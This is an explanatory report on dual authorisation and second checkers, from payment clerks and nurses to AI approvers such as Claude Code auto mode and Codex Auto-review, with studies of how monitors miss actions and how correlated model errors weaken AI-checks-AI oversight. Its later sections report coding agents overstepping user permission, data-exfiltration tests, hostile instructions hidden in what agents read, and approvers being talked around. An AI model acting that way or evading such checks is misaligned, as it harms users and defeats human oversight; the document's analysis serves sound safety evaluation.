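The formulas so far assume that a checker works just as carefully with a colleague as alone, but there is evidence that people relax when they know of a second check. If each checker's miss rate rises to b, two independent checkers let through b² of the harmful requests. They do worse than one careful checker with miss rate a once b is greater than √a. With a = 0.2, the threshold is about 45%. If each checker misses half, 25 of every 100 harmful payments go out instead of 20, despite the company paying for twice as many reviews.

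When the two checkers' errors are correlated, a smaller drop in care is enough to erase the pair's advantage. At ρ = 0.5, two checkers do worse than one careful checker once each misses more than about 31% of harmful requests. If the single checker is very good, the pair's miss rates can rise by a larger factor. For example, if one person working alone misses only 1% of harmful requests, each member of an independent pair would have to miss 10%, ten times as many, before the pair lost its advantage.

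Checkers who relax may stop reading the invoices, which makes them worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and is never an improvement. Or they may read just as carefully but refuse only when the signs of fraud are stronger. Suppose two independent checkers both relax in this second way, so that each misses 40% of harmful requests but wrongly refuses only 1.3% of harmless ones. Together they let 16 harmful payments through and refuse about 256 harmless ones. This is better on both counts than one checker at the original standard, who lets 20 through and refuses 495. A company should therefore measure wrongful refusals as well as misses before it concludes that its checkers have become lazy.

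### Both must approve, or either may

A system with two approvers doesn't have to require both to agree. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) compares two ways to combine fallible judges. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if both approve it. In a "polyarchy", a project that the first judge rejects goes to the second, and either can accept it. The hierarchy represents a bureaucracy and the polyarchy a market, where an inventor whom one firm turns down can try another. Despite the name, the judges in the hierarchy have equal power to refuse, so it matches dual authorisation.

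When the judges apply the same standards under both rules, a polyarchy always accepts more projects, good and bad. The two rules differ only when the judges disagree. A polyarchy accepts these projects and a hierarchy rejects them, so the better rule depends on whether projects with split verdicts are worth accepting on average. Let g be the chance that one judge approves a good project and a the chance that one judge approves a bad one. If G is the gain from a good project, L the loss from a bad one, and h the share of projects that are bad, the hierarchy wins when:

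h × L × a(1 − a) > (1 − h) × G × g(1 − g)

If good and bad projects are equally common and the gain equals the loss, the polyarchy does better when a judge is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. A second chance then helps good projects more than bad ones. The hierarchy does better when accepting a bad project is the more likely mistake. Conditions favour the hierarchy more when bad projects are more common or cause larger losses.

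With the payments figures, two independent checkers disagree on 32 harmful requests and 940 harmless ones. Requiring both to approve means refusing all of these, which makes sense if the 32 harmful requests would cost more than the 940 wrongful refusals. At $500 per wrongful refusal, the average loss per harmful request would have to exceed about $14,700. Requiring both approvals also takes more reviews, because the second checker must review everything the first approved, rather than only what the first refused. At $40 a review, this raises the threshold to about $25,800. For smaller losses, letting either checker approve would be cheaper, though a single checker or none might be cheaper still.

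Sah and Stiglitz also considered judges who choose their own standards. In a hierarchy, each judge knows that a colleague will recheck an approval, so each approves more readily. In a polyarchy, nobody will recheck an approval, and another judge has already rejected some of the projects, so each judge is stricter. This can change which rule is better. In one worked example, where gains and losses were equal, the polyarchy earned more when most projects were bad. The example has little direct bearing on payments, where one forgery may cost far more than a good payment gains. But if checkers adjust their standards in this way, a company can't predict the effect of a new approval rule from how its checkers behaved under the old one.

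A company may also turn its hierarchy into a polyarchy by accident. Suppose two people must approve each payment, but an employee can resubmit a refused request to a different pair. If a harmful request has a 4% chance of approval by each independent pair, its chance of getting through within five attempts is about 18%, nearly as high as with a single checker. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, firms cannot tell which projects another firm has already rejected unless those projects are labelled. The payments software should label refused requests and send any that are resubmitted back to the people who refused them.

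### k-of-n approval

Multi-party authorisation requires any k of n named approvers to agree. Dual authorisation by a fixed pair is 2-of-2, and a polyarchy of two is 1-of-2. If each approver independently approves a certain kind of request with probability p, the chance that at least k approve is:

Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. For a harmful request in the payments example p is 0.2, and for a harmless one it is 0.95. The formula gives these results:

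| Approvals needed | Harmful payments that go out | Harmless payments refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20 | 495 |
| 1 of 2 | 36 | 25 |
| 2 of 2 | 4 | 965 |
| 1 of 3 | 49 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 10 | 72 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 1,412 |

A 2-of-3 rule is better than a single checker on both counts. The third person only has to decide when the first two disagree, which happens with about 970 of the 10,000 requests, so the rule takes about 20,970 reviews, compared with 20,000 if two people review everything. Compared with 2-of-2, the company lets through 6 more harmful payments but wrongly refuses about 890 fewer harmless ones. A 2-of-3 rule also keeps working when one approver is on holiday.

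*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how many approvals a committee should require. Majority rule is best if members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, and a randomly chosen project would break even. The committee should require more approvals as bad projects become more common or more costly. If it adds members, the number of required approvals should also rise, but by less than the number of new members. Expensive reviewers are a reason to have a smaller committee.

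Leaving aside the cost of reviews, requiring two of the three payment checkers to approve is the best of the three possible rules when the average loss from a harmful payment is between about $900 and $70,000. Above $70,000, all three should have to approve. If 5% of requests were harmful instead of 1%, this upper boundary would fall to about $13,400. About 1 in 10,600 of the payments that all three approve is still harmful. If a harmful payment would cost $10 million, the expected loss on each approved payment is therefore more than $900, while refusing it costs $500. In that case, the company should get better evidence, such as by visiting the supplier, before it lets anyone approve the payment.

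All these figures assume that the checkers err independently, and correlated errors badly weaken a 2-of-3 rule. In the earlier case, a third of harmful requests are skilful forgeries that each checker misses 60% of the time. Two or more of the three checkers will approve about 65% of those forgeries, so nearly 22 harmful payments go out, compared with 12 under a 2-of-2 rule. That is slightly more than with one checker, because a majority errs more often than a single member whenever each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

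An employee planning a fraud under a 2-of-3 rule can also seek out the two most gullible or corrupt approvers. A longer list of approvers makes this easier. A company that requires approval from any 2 of 20 qualified people should have software pick the pair at random, so that the requester cannot choose them.

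## How well human second checkers perform

Hospitals offer some of the best evidence on how much a second person adds, because nurses often double-check medicines before giving them to patients, and researchers can compare what a patient received with what the doctor prescribed.

### Double-checking medicines

Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched five databases and found only 13 studies that measured either the effect of double-checking or how often nurses did it. They rated three as good quality. One found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no significant difference, and the third reported only how often nurses complied. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

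In the study with the positive result, researchers observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double-check. The study that found no significant difference was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, in which the researchers planted a wrong dose. Only 9% of the pairs in the single-check group noticed it, compared with 33% of those who had to double-check. With so few pairs, even this large gap could be due to chance. The groups also handled different drugs, insulin in the double-check group and a sedative in the other, and nurses may be more careful with insulin.

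*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records, without knowing which doses the nurses had double-checked. Hospital policy required a second nurse for 3,563 doses, and the nurses complied for more than 90% of them. The nurses made 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the others. These rates are high partly because they include departures from hospital policy and manufacturers' instructions as well as wrong drugs and doses.

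The study's comparison is too imprecise to show whether these checks helped, because only 231 of the 3,563 doses lacked a complete double-check. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the results are compatible with double-checking reducing the odds of an error by about a third or increasing them by about a fifth. The hospital spent about A$2.7 million a year on these checks, and each took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. At that speed, a second person would need about 1,070 hours to review the payments agent's 10,000 requests.

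Double-checking looked more useful when nurses chose to do it. Policy made double-checking optional for 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for it on 416. They made 29 errors per 100 of these doses, compared with 37 per 100 of the rest. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. A nurse who is unsure about a dose gives a colleague a reason to look closely, which a routine check does not. However, nurses may also have asked for help when they had time to be careful anyway. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for experience and multitasking but could not adjust for everything that makes a nurse careful. A company could still apply this at little cost by letting clerks ask for a second opinion on any payment, including those below the threshold for a mandatory one.

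### Independent and primed checks

In an independent check, the second nurse works out what the patient should receive without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals part of the answer, for example by naming the drug, and the second may then look only for confirmation. The Sydney hospital's policy required independent checks and included a flow chart showing how to do them, but only 36 of the 3,563 mandatory checks (1%) were independent, while 3,296 were primed. Almost all of the study's evidence is therefore about primed checks.

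The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, had made a similar point about the earlier research. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* argued that the weak evidence was no reason to abandon the practice, and that hospitals should use independent checks selectively. That was reasonable, but nobody had yet shown that independent checks worked better than a single nurse.

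A randomised trial published in March 2026 compared single checking with independent double-checking. Pairs of nurses, 82 nurses in all from two children's hospitals, used both systems in two-hour simulations with planted errors. They caught 66% of the errors when checking alone and 78% with an independent double-check, which took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

Pairs of nurses missed 22% of errors, compared with about 34% for a nurse working alone. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than the formula for two independent checkers predicts. If two equally careful nurses made unrelated mistakes, both would miss about 11% of errors. The gap could mean that both nurses tended to miss the same errors, with a correlation of about 0.5. Alternatively, their mistakes may have been unrelated, but each nurse became less careful when working in a pair and missed about 47%. The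 overall figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Other results from the trial suggest that some nurses did relax. Those with less than five years' experience caught 73% of errors alone and 67% with a double-check, a difference that could be due to chance. But they caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this tendency to put less effort into a shared task social loafing. It is not inevitable, since experienced nurses improved from 63% alone to 83% with a double-check. The trial does not support pairing two beginners in the hope that they will make up for each other's inexperience.

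The nurses in the trial knew they were in a study of checking. In ordinary work, staff may barely check at all. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a drug-safety simulation with planted errors and hazards, doctors, nurses and healthcare assistants caught or avoided a median of six out of eight problems, but did a median of only one of the seven steps in a proper double-check. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the reasons for skipping it. It also warns that a record of a completed double-check does not mean that anyone checked independently. Similarly, two names beside each transaction in a payments log do not mean that the second person checked it independently.

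### Two people who cheat together

Companies also use a second person to prevent fraud, and how well checkers catch honest mistakes is a poor guide to how well that works. In laboratory experiments, researchers can give pairs of people a reason to cheat and compare them with individuals.

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, had pairs play a dice game. The first player rolled a die privately and reported a number. The second player saw that report, then also rolled privately and reported a number. If the reported numbers matched, each player received that many euros; otherwise, neither received anything. Honest players would match in 16.7% of rounds. The pairs reported a match in 81.5%, and half of the second players reported a match in all 20 rounds. People who played both roles alone reported matches in 55% of rounds. Having a partner therefore made lying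 more common, even though the partner could see the suspicious run of results.

Weisel and Shalvi also paid some second players a fixed euro per round whatever they reported. Reported matches fell to about 42%, still far more than honest play would produce, so some people lied purely for their partner's benefit. Fixing the first player's pay instead had a similar effect. A company should therefore make sure neither approver gains from the payments they approve, including through a shared bonus for paying suppliers quickly.

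The second player in this game could match a lie but had no formal duty to stop one. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested an explicit veto. One participant could send a bribe to an official, who could reject it, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and return a favour. The favour earned the briber more than it cost the official, but outsiders lost more than the two gained together. In some sessions, a pair of officials had to decide jointly. If they still disagreed after two votes and a minute of online chat, the honest option took effect.

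A single official completed the corrupt deal in 25% of cases. Pairs completed it in 47% of cases when each official received the full bribe, and in 42% when they split it. If the two officials had decided independently and each been willing in 25% of cases, pairs would have completed it in only about 6% of cases. Schikora's analysis of the chats found that arguments about profit displaced concern for others.

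These results may overstate the danger to a company. The players faced no punishment, and they stayed together for ten rounds, which gave them time to build a profitable relationship. A deal also failed if an official kept the bribe without returning the favour, so pairs may have completed more deals partly because they kept their bargains with the briber more reliably, rather than because they had fewer scruples. Klaus Abbink found in 2004 that bribery fell when bribers and officials changed partners every round, which supports choosing approvers at random.

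A second person can also make bribery less common. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested a bribery game with two decision-makers on the briber's side instead of the official's. The second decision-maker had no effect in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues combined results from 10,923 participants in experiments on joint cheating. Leib writes that dishonesty spreads between partners, and that groups are more honest when they believe their lies hurt others. Approvers should therefore know who would lose money from a bad payment, though that may not be enough. In some of Schikora's sessions, corrupt deals reduced a donation to Doctors without Borders, but he found no significant difference in how often people made them.

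### How adding people can reduce safety

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in his 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra safeguards can make a dangerous system less safe. He was writing about proposals to add guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Engineers often add a backup component on the assumption that it fails independently of the original. Sagan objected that the backup can cause failures of its own, and that people change their behaviour when they know it is there.

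One danger is a common failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. An extra guard, for example, may be working with thieves, and will have a key and know the alarms. Suppose one guard in 1,000 would help a thief. A site with 20 guards has about a 2% chance of employing at least one, and a site with 40 has about a 4% chance. If one insider is enough to defeat the other guards, hiring more guards makes theft easier. If a thief needs two insiders to agree, the risk is much smaller. The second person should therefore not be able to do alone what dual authorisation is meant to prevent.

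Sagan's second concern was shirking, where each person leaves the work to somebody else. The less experienced nurses in the 2026 trial seem to have done this, though experienced nurses gained from having a partner. His third was overcompensation, where an organisation takes more risk because it has better protection. For example, two independent checkers would reduce the number of harmful payments that go out from 20 to 4. If the company then felt safe enough to let its agent make payments ten times as large, its expected loss would be double the original.

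Sagan describes ways that redundancy can fail, which does not mean that it usually does. A company has to find out whether they apply to it. Overcompensation is especially easy to miss, because the checkers will do well in tests while the company's exposure grows elsewhere.

### Two people in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could not get back in because airlines had reinforced their cockpit doors after the 11 September attacks to keep hijackers out. Within days, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended that at least two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant would usually come in when one pilot went to the toilet.

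An attendant in the cockpit could have opened the door for the captain on the Germanwings flight. But most attendants cannot judge whether a pilot has set the right altitude, so they would not meet the U.S. Air Force's requirement that each member of a two-person team be able to promptly detect an incorrect act. Even a qualified person may be unable to intervene successfully. American investigators attributed the 1999 crash of EgyptAir flight 990 to the relief first officer's control inputs, a finding Egypt disputed. The captain had returned to the cockpit during the dive but could not save the aircraft.

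The agency relaxed its recommendation in 2016 and let airlines decide after assessing their own risks. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. Critics, including pilots, argued that swapping people kept the cockpit door open for longer and gave many more employees routine access to the cockpit. As in Sagan's argument about extra guards, an airline that worries about one pilot in thousands must also consider the risk from its cabin crew, who are more numerous.

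Pilots deliberately crash airliners so rarely that decades of data would not show whether the rule helped. The case for it depends on how much an attendant could do in the few minutes available, compared with the added risk at the door. European regulators also introduced psychological assessments and support programmes for pilots, which address the reason a pilot might crash deliberately and do not rely on an attendant noticing in time.

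### People who review AI

A person who approves an AI agent's request usually does a primed check, because they see the agent's proposal, such as a payment, and its explanation of why the proposal is correct before forming a view. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which researchers call automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%. All of them could see the image and were trained to read it, so access to the evidence was not enough to prevent automation bias.

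Training in the use of AI may not be enough either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors with 20 hours of such training. All of them could consult a language model's recommendations on six cases and were free to ignore the advice. For one group, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. That group's diagnostic score averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the other group. The experiment was small and used written cases, so the size of the effect may differ in a hospital.

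Reviewers could give their own answer before seeing the AI's. A payments clerk might read the invoice, enter the account number it shows and only then see the agent's proposal. This makes the check more independent but takes longer, so a company that uses an agent to save time will be tempted to skip this step.

The volume of requests makes the problem worse. Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer, may ask permission many times in an afternoon. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. It presented the figure as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as the number of requests grows, and offered automated approval as a partial replacement for human approval. Developers can also reduce the number of requests by sandboxing the agent, which confines it to chosen files and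 network connections. Anthropic said in 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use.

Many people eventually stop reviewing each action. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from second authoriser to overseer. This may be a sensible use of their attention as long as mistakes are easy to reverse.

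### Why refusal rates prove little

An approval rate of 93% could come from careful reviewers and a reliable agent, or from people who click "yes" without reading and occasionally click "no" because they have changed their minds. Suppose four different checkers review the payments agent's 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful:

| Checker | Requests refused | Harmful requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
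| Approves everything | 0 | 0 |
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 100 |
| Misses 20% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones | 575 | 80 |
| Refuses 5.75% of requests at random | 575 | About 6 |

The perfect checker approves 99% of payments, only one percentage point fewer than the checker who approves everything. A manager who looked only at approval rates might consider both careless, and would probably prefer the checker who refuses at random. Requiring a minimum number of refusals would be worse, because checkers could meet it by rejecting harmless payments.

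A change in the refusal rate can still be worth investigating. If a checker's refusals fall from 6% to 1% in a month, the agent may have improved, the mix of payments may have changed, or the checker may have stopped reading. The time spent on each decision helps to tell these apart. Nobody can compare an invoice with a supplier's record in two seconds. A request that stays open for ten minutes is weaker evidence that the checker read it, since the checker may have been doing something else.

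### Testing checkers with planted cases

To measure the miss rate, the company has to know which requests are harmful, and the simplest way to know is to plant some. Airport security does this with software that projects pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real bags and then shows the screeners whether they spotted them. Undercover tests check the whole procedure. In 2015, ABC News reported that investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

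For the payments agent, someone outside the review team would write false requests based on past frauds, such as a copied invoice with one digit of the account number changed. The software would mix them into the normal queue at random times and would have to block each one from reaching the bank, even if both checkers approved it. The planted requests should vary in difficulty and look like the agent's other work, because checkers who can recognise a test will pass it without being any better at their jobs.

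A small test gives only a rough estimate of a checker's miss rate. If a checker misses 10 out of 50 planted requests, the measured miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. With 40 misses out of 200, the range narrows to between 15% and 26%. A checker who catches all 50 could still have a true miss rate of about 6%. The company should also have someone re-examine a sample of refusals, since a checker who rejects everything would catch every planted request.

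The same test can show whether two checkers tend to miss the same things. Suppose both separately review 200 planted requests and each misses 40. If their mistakes are independent, about 8 requests should get past both. If 24 get past both, the correlation is 0.5, and the second checker catches only 16 of the 40 requests the first missed, rather than about 32.

Planting cases can also improve the checkers' performance, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target object missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Adding 200 planted requests to the agent's 10,000 would raise the harmful share from 1% to almost 3%. This increase may make the checkers more alert, so the company should not assume that the measured miss rate will last if it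 stops the tests.

Planted cases test checkers only on frauds that the company already knows about, and a new kind of forgery may fool everyone. They are also a poor test for collusion, since a dishonest clerk can catch every planted invoice and still approve a friend's. Tests should include the end of a shift and the busiest days, when a checker is most likely to be tired or rushed. The company should repeat them when the agent's work changes, because a clerk who reliably spots forged invoices may be much worse at judging a loan. In The Business Times, Pan notes that agents act much faster than people revise the rules, and urges banks to reconsider their checkpoints as agents take on new tasks.

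## AI systems as the second checker

An AI checker could review the payments agent's 10,000 requests within hours, without fatigue and for a small fraction of a second person's wages.

Software companies have begun to use AI reviewers mainly because of the volume of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) points out that coding agents quickly produce more code than people can check thoroughly. Many users respond by checking less. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users have written standing approvals, many of them broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. An AI checker may therefore be reviewing work that no one would otherwise have checked, rather than taking over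 from a careful person.

### How an automated approver works

Anthropic and OpenAI both have AI approvers that do the job of the person who used to click "approve". Anthropic's is called auto mode, and in August 2026 the company made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team subscriptions. OpenAI's is called Auto-review and is part of its coding agent, Codex.

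Most actions never reach the approver. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, since developers can inspect and undo the edits. Codex reviews only actions that would reach outside the sandbox, such as contacting a website or changing files elsewhere on the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the approver, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720.

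OpenAI and Anthropic give their approvers different evidence. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible remarks, its commands and their results, plus the exact action the agent proposes. The approver can also look things up but rarely does. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the approver sees only what the user wrote and what the agent did. This restriction keeps the agent from talking the approver into a bad decision, and keeps out hostile instructions hidden in web pages the agent has read. In tests, Anthropic's approver did worse when it saw the fuller transcript. Without the user's messages, it caught the most dangerous actions but also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

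Anthropic's choice suits coding better than payments. An approver that sees only the clerk's instruction and the payment request can judge whether the clerk authorised a payment to that supplier. It cannot spot a forged invoice, because Anthropic's design would remove the invoice. To catch the forgery, the payments company would have to show the approver the invoice, which would also expose the approver to whatever the forger wrote there.

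Anthropic's approver decides in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and blocks when in doubt. Anything it blocks goes to a slower second stage, where the same model reasons about the action before deciding. The first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduces this to 0.4%. But the second stage approves some dangerous actions that the first blocked, which raises the miss rate on one set of real cases from 6.6% to 17%. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms this is a polyarchy, because an action goes ahead if either stage approves it.

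When the approver refuses, the agent is given the reason and told to find a safer method instead of a way around the block. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time. Both products limit repeated attempts. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the task after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A Codex user can overrule a refusal, but only for one attempt at that exact action, and the approver still reviews it and may refuse again.

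### The error rates that developers publish

| Approver | Harmful actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases of the agent overstepping | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands in a user study | 11% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Artificial cases of the agent overstepping | 9.7% |
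| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Artificial cases of hostile instructions hidden in what the agent reads | 0.7% |

Each company wrote or chose its own cases, so the table cannot show which approver is better. The 17% is the most informative figure because it comes from real sessions, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases also leave out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

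If Anthropic's rates of 17% and 0.4% carried over to the payments agent, the AI checker would let through 17 harmful payments and refuse about 40 harmless ones, compared with 20 and 495 for the human checker. But there is no reason to expect the rates to carry over, because recognising a forged invoice is a different task from judging whether a user wanted a file deleted.

A test with deliberately ambiguous tasks gave much worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment in which auto mode failed to stop 81% of the 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission and blocked about 20% of the 111 actions that stayed within it. Even among the kinds of action that auto mode sends to its approver, it missed 70% of those that went beyond permission. These results are weak evidence about ordinary work, but they suggest that the approver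 is weak where the user's instructions are vague.

In Anthropic's own comparison, the approver still did far better than people. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose and Anthropic had an interest in the result.

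The study also shows that a person who approves prompts out of habit adds little to an AI checker. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would have reduced the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. A company that adds a person behind the AI needs that person to do more than click through prompts.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work.

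### The case against agents checking agents

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the field based on interviews and a workshop with experts, argues that multi-party authorisation is weaker when one AI agent acts and another approves than when two people divide the work. Multi-party authorisation works because the reviewers know different things and make mostly unrelated errors. Agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, and the same misleading input may fool them all. Gekker and colleagues recommend that no system rely on agents reviewing agents as its main safeguard. They consider human review, limits built into hardware, and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system cannot do certain things) more independent.

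Several people who wrote the agenda work for companies that sell AI testing or monitoring, which they disclose. The agenda does not measure how far agents' errors overlap. People are also less independent than its argument suggests, since the pairs of nurses in the 2026 trial did about as well as two checkers whose misses had a correlation of 0.5. The case against AI checkers depends on whether their errors overlap more than people's do, or are harder to separate.

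### How far models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models' answers to another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

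Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers seem plausible to everyone. The 60% measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, which is not the kind of correlation used in the payments formula. A checker that can only approve or refuse has just one way to miss a harmful request, so the relevant figure is how often both models are wrong at once.

Kim and colleagues' experiment with AI judges is closer to dual authorisation. They used one model's answers to mark another's, and found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. When both models made the same mistake, the judge marked the wrong answer as correct. A checker that misreads an invoice the same way as the payments agent will find nothing wrong with the payment.

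Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. The measure, called CAPA, is:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

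Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same answer, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the chance that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would do so. CAPA is 0 for models that agree no more than chance, and higher for models whose mistakes are more similar.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models resemble each other and deserve high scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

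These studies used models from 2024 or earlier, but newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues estimated that the three provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adjusting for how hard weaker models found each case hardly changed the correlation on this set, so the models probably didn't share errors just because some cases are hard for everyone.

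*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research on different questions. These figures support the security agenda, but the nurses' results suggest that the gap between AI systems and people is much smaller for some tasks.

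### Overlap between the agent and its checker

For the payments agent, the most important overlap is between its errors and those of whatever checks it. The agent requests payment on a forged invoice only if it has accepted the invoice as genuine, so the only forgeries that reach the checker are those the agent missed.

Suppose the agent and an AI checker each miss 8% of forgeries, about the error rate of the judges in Hossain and colleagues' test. Out of 1,250 forged invoices, the agent rejects 1,150 and requests payment for 100. If the checker's errors were unrelated to the agent's, it would miss 8 of those 100. With a correlation of 0.56, the formula for correlated checkers gives a 4.8% chance that both miss a forgery. That is about 60 of the 1,250, so the AI checker would miss about 60 of the 100 harmful requests, three times as many as the human checker.

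The correlation for invoices could be very different from 0.56. But a company could easily overlook this problem, because the same checker would catch 92% of forgeries in a test on a random sample. The company should test the checker on mistakes the agent has made. Anthropic's approver missed 17% of real cases of overstepping and only 5.7% of artificial attempts to send data out. This fits the pattern, though the two sets contain different kinds of action.

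Adding more AI checkers may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the best single judge did better than a panel of nine, because weaker judges with similar errors diluted its vote.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

An AI system can also decide which cases need a second person, keeping that person for the cases where the risk is highest. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested this in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women, screened in 2021 and 2022, to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

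The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on higher-scoring images. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

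With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The share of women who were called back but did not have cancer was almost the same, 1.5% with AI support and 1.4% without. Doctors diagnose interval cancers after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These cancers are the closest thing in screening to a count of misses, although some of the tumours were not yet visible at the time of screening. The Lancet published the interval cancer results in January 2026. The rate per woman was 12% lower with AI support, but the result is compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading, but did not show that AI support was better.

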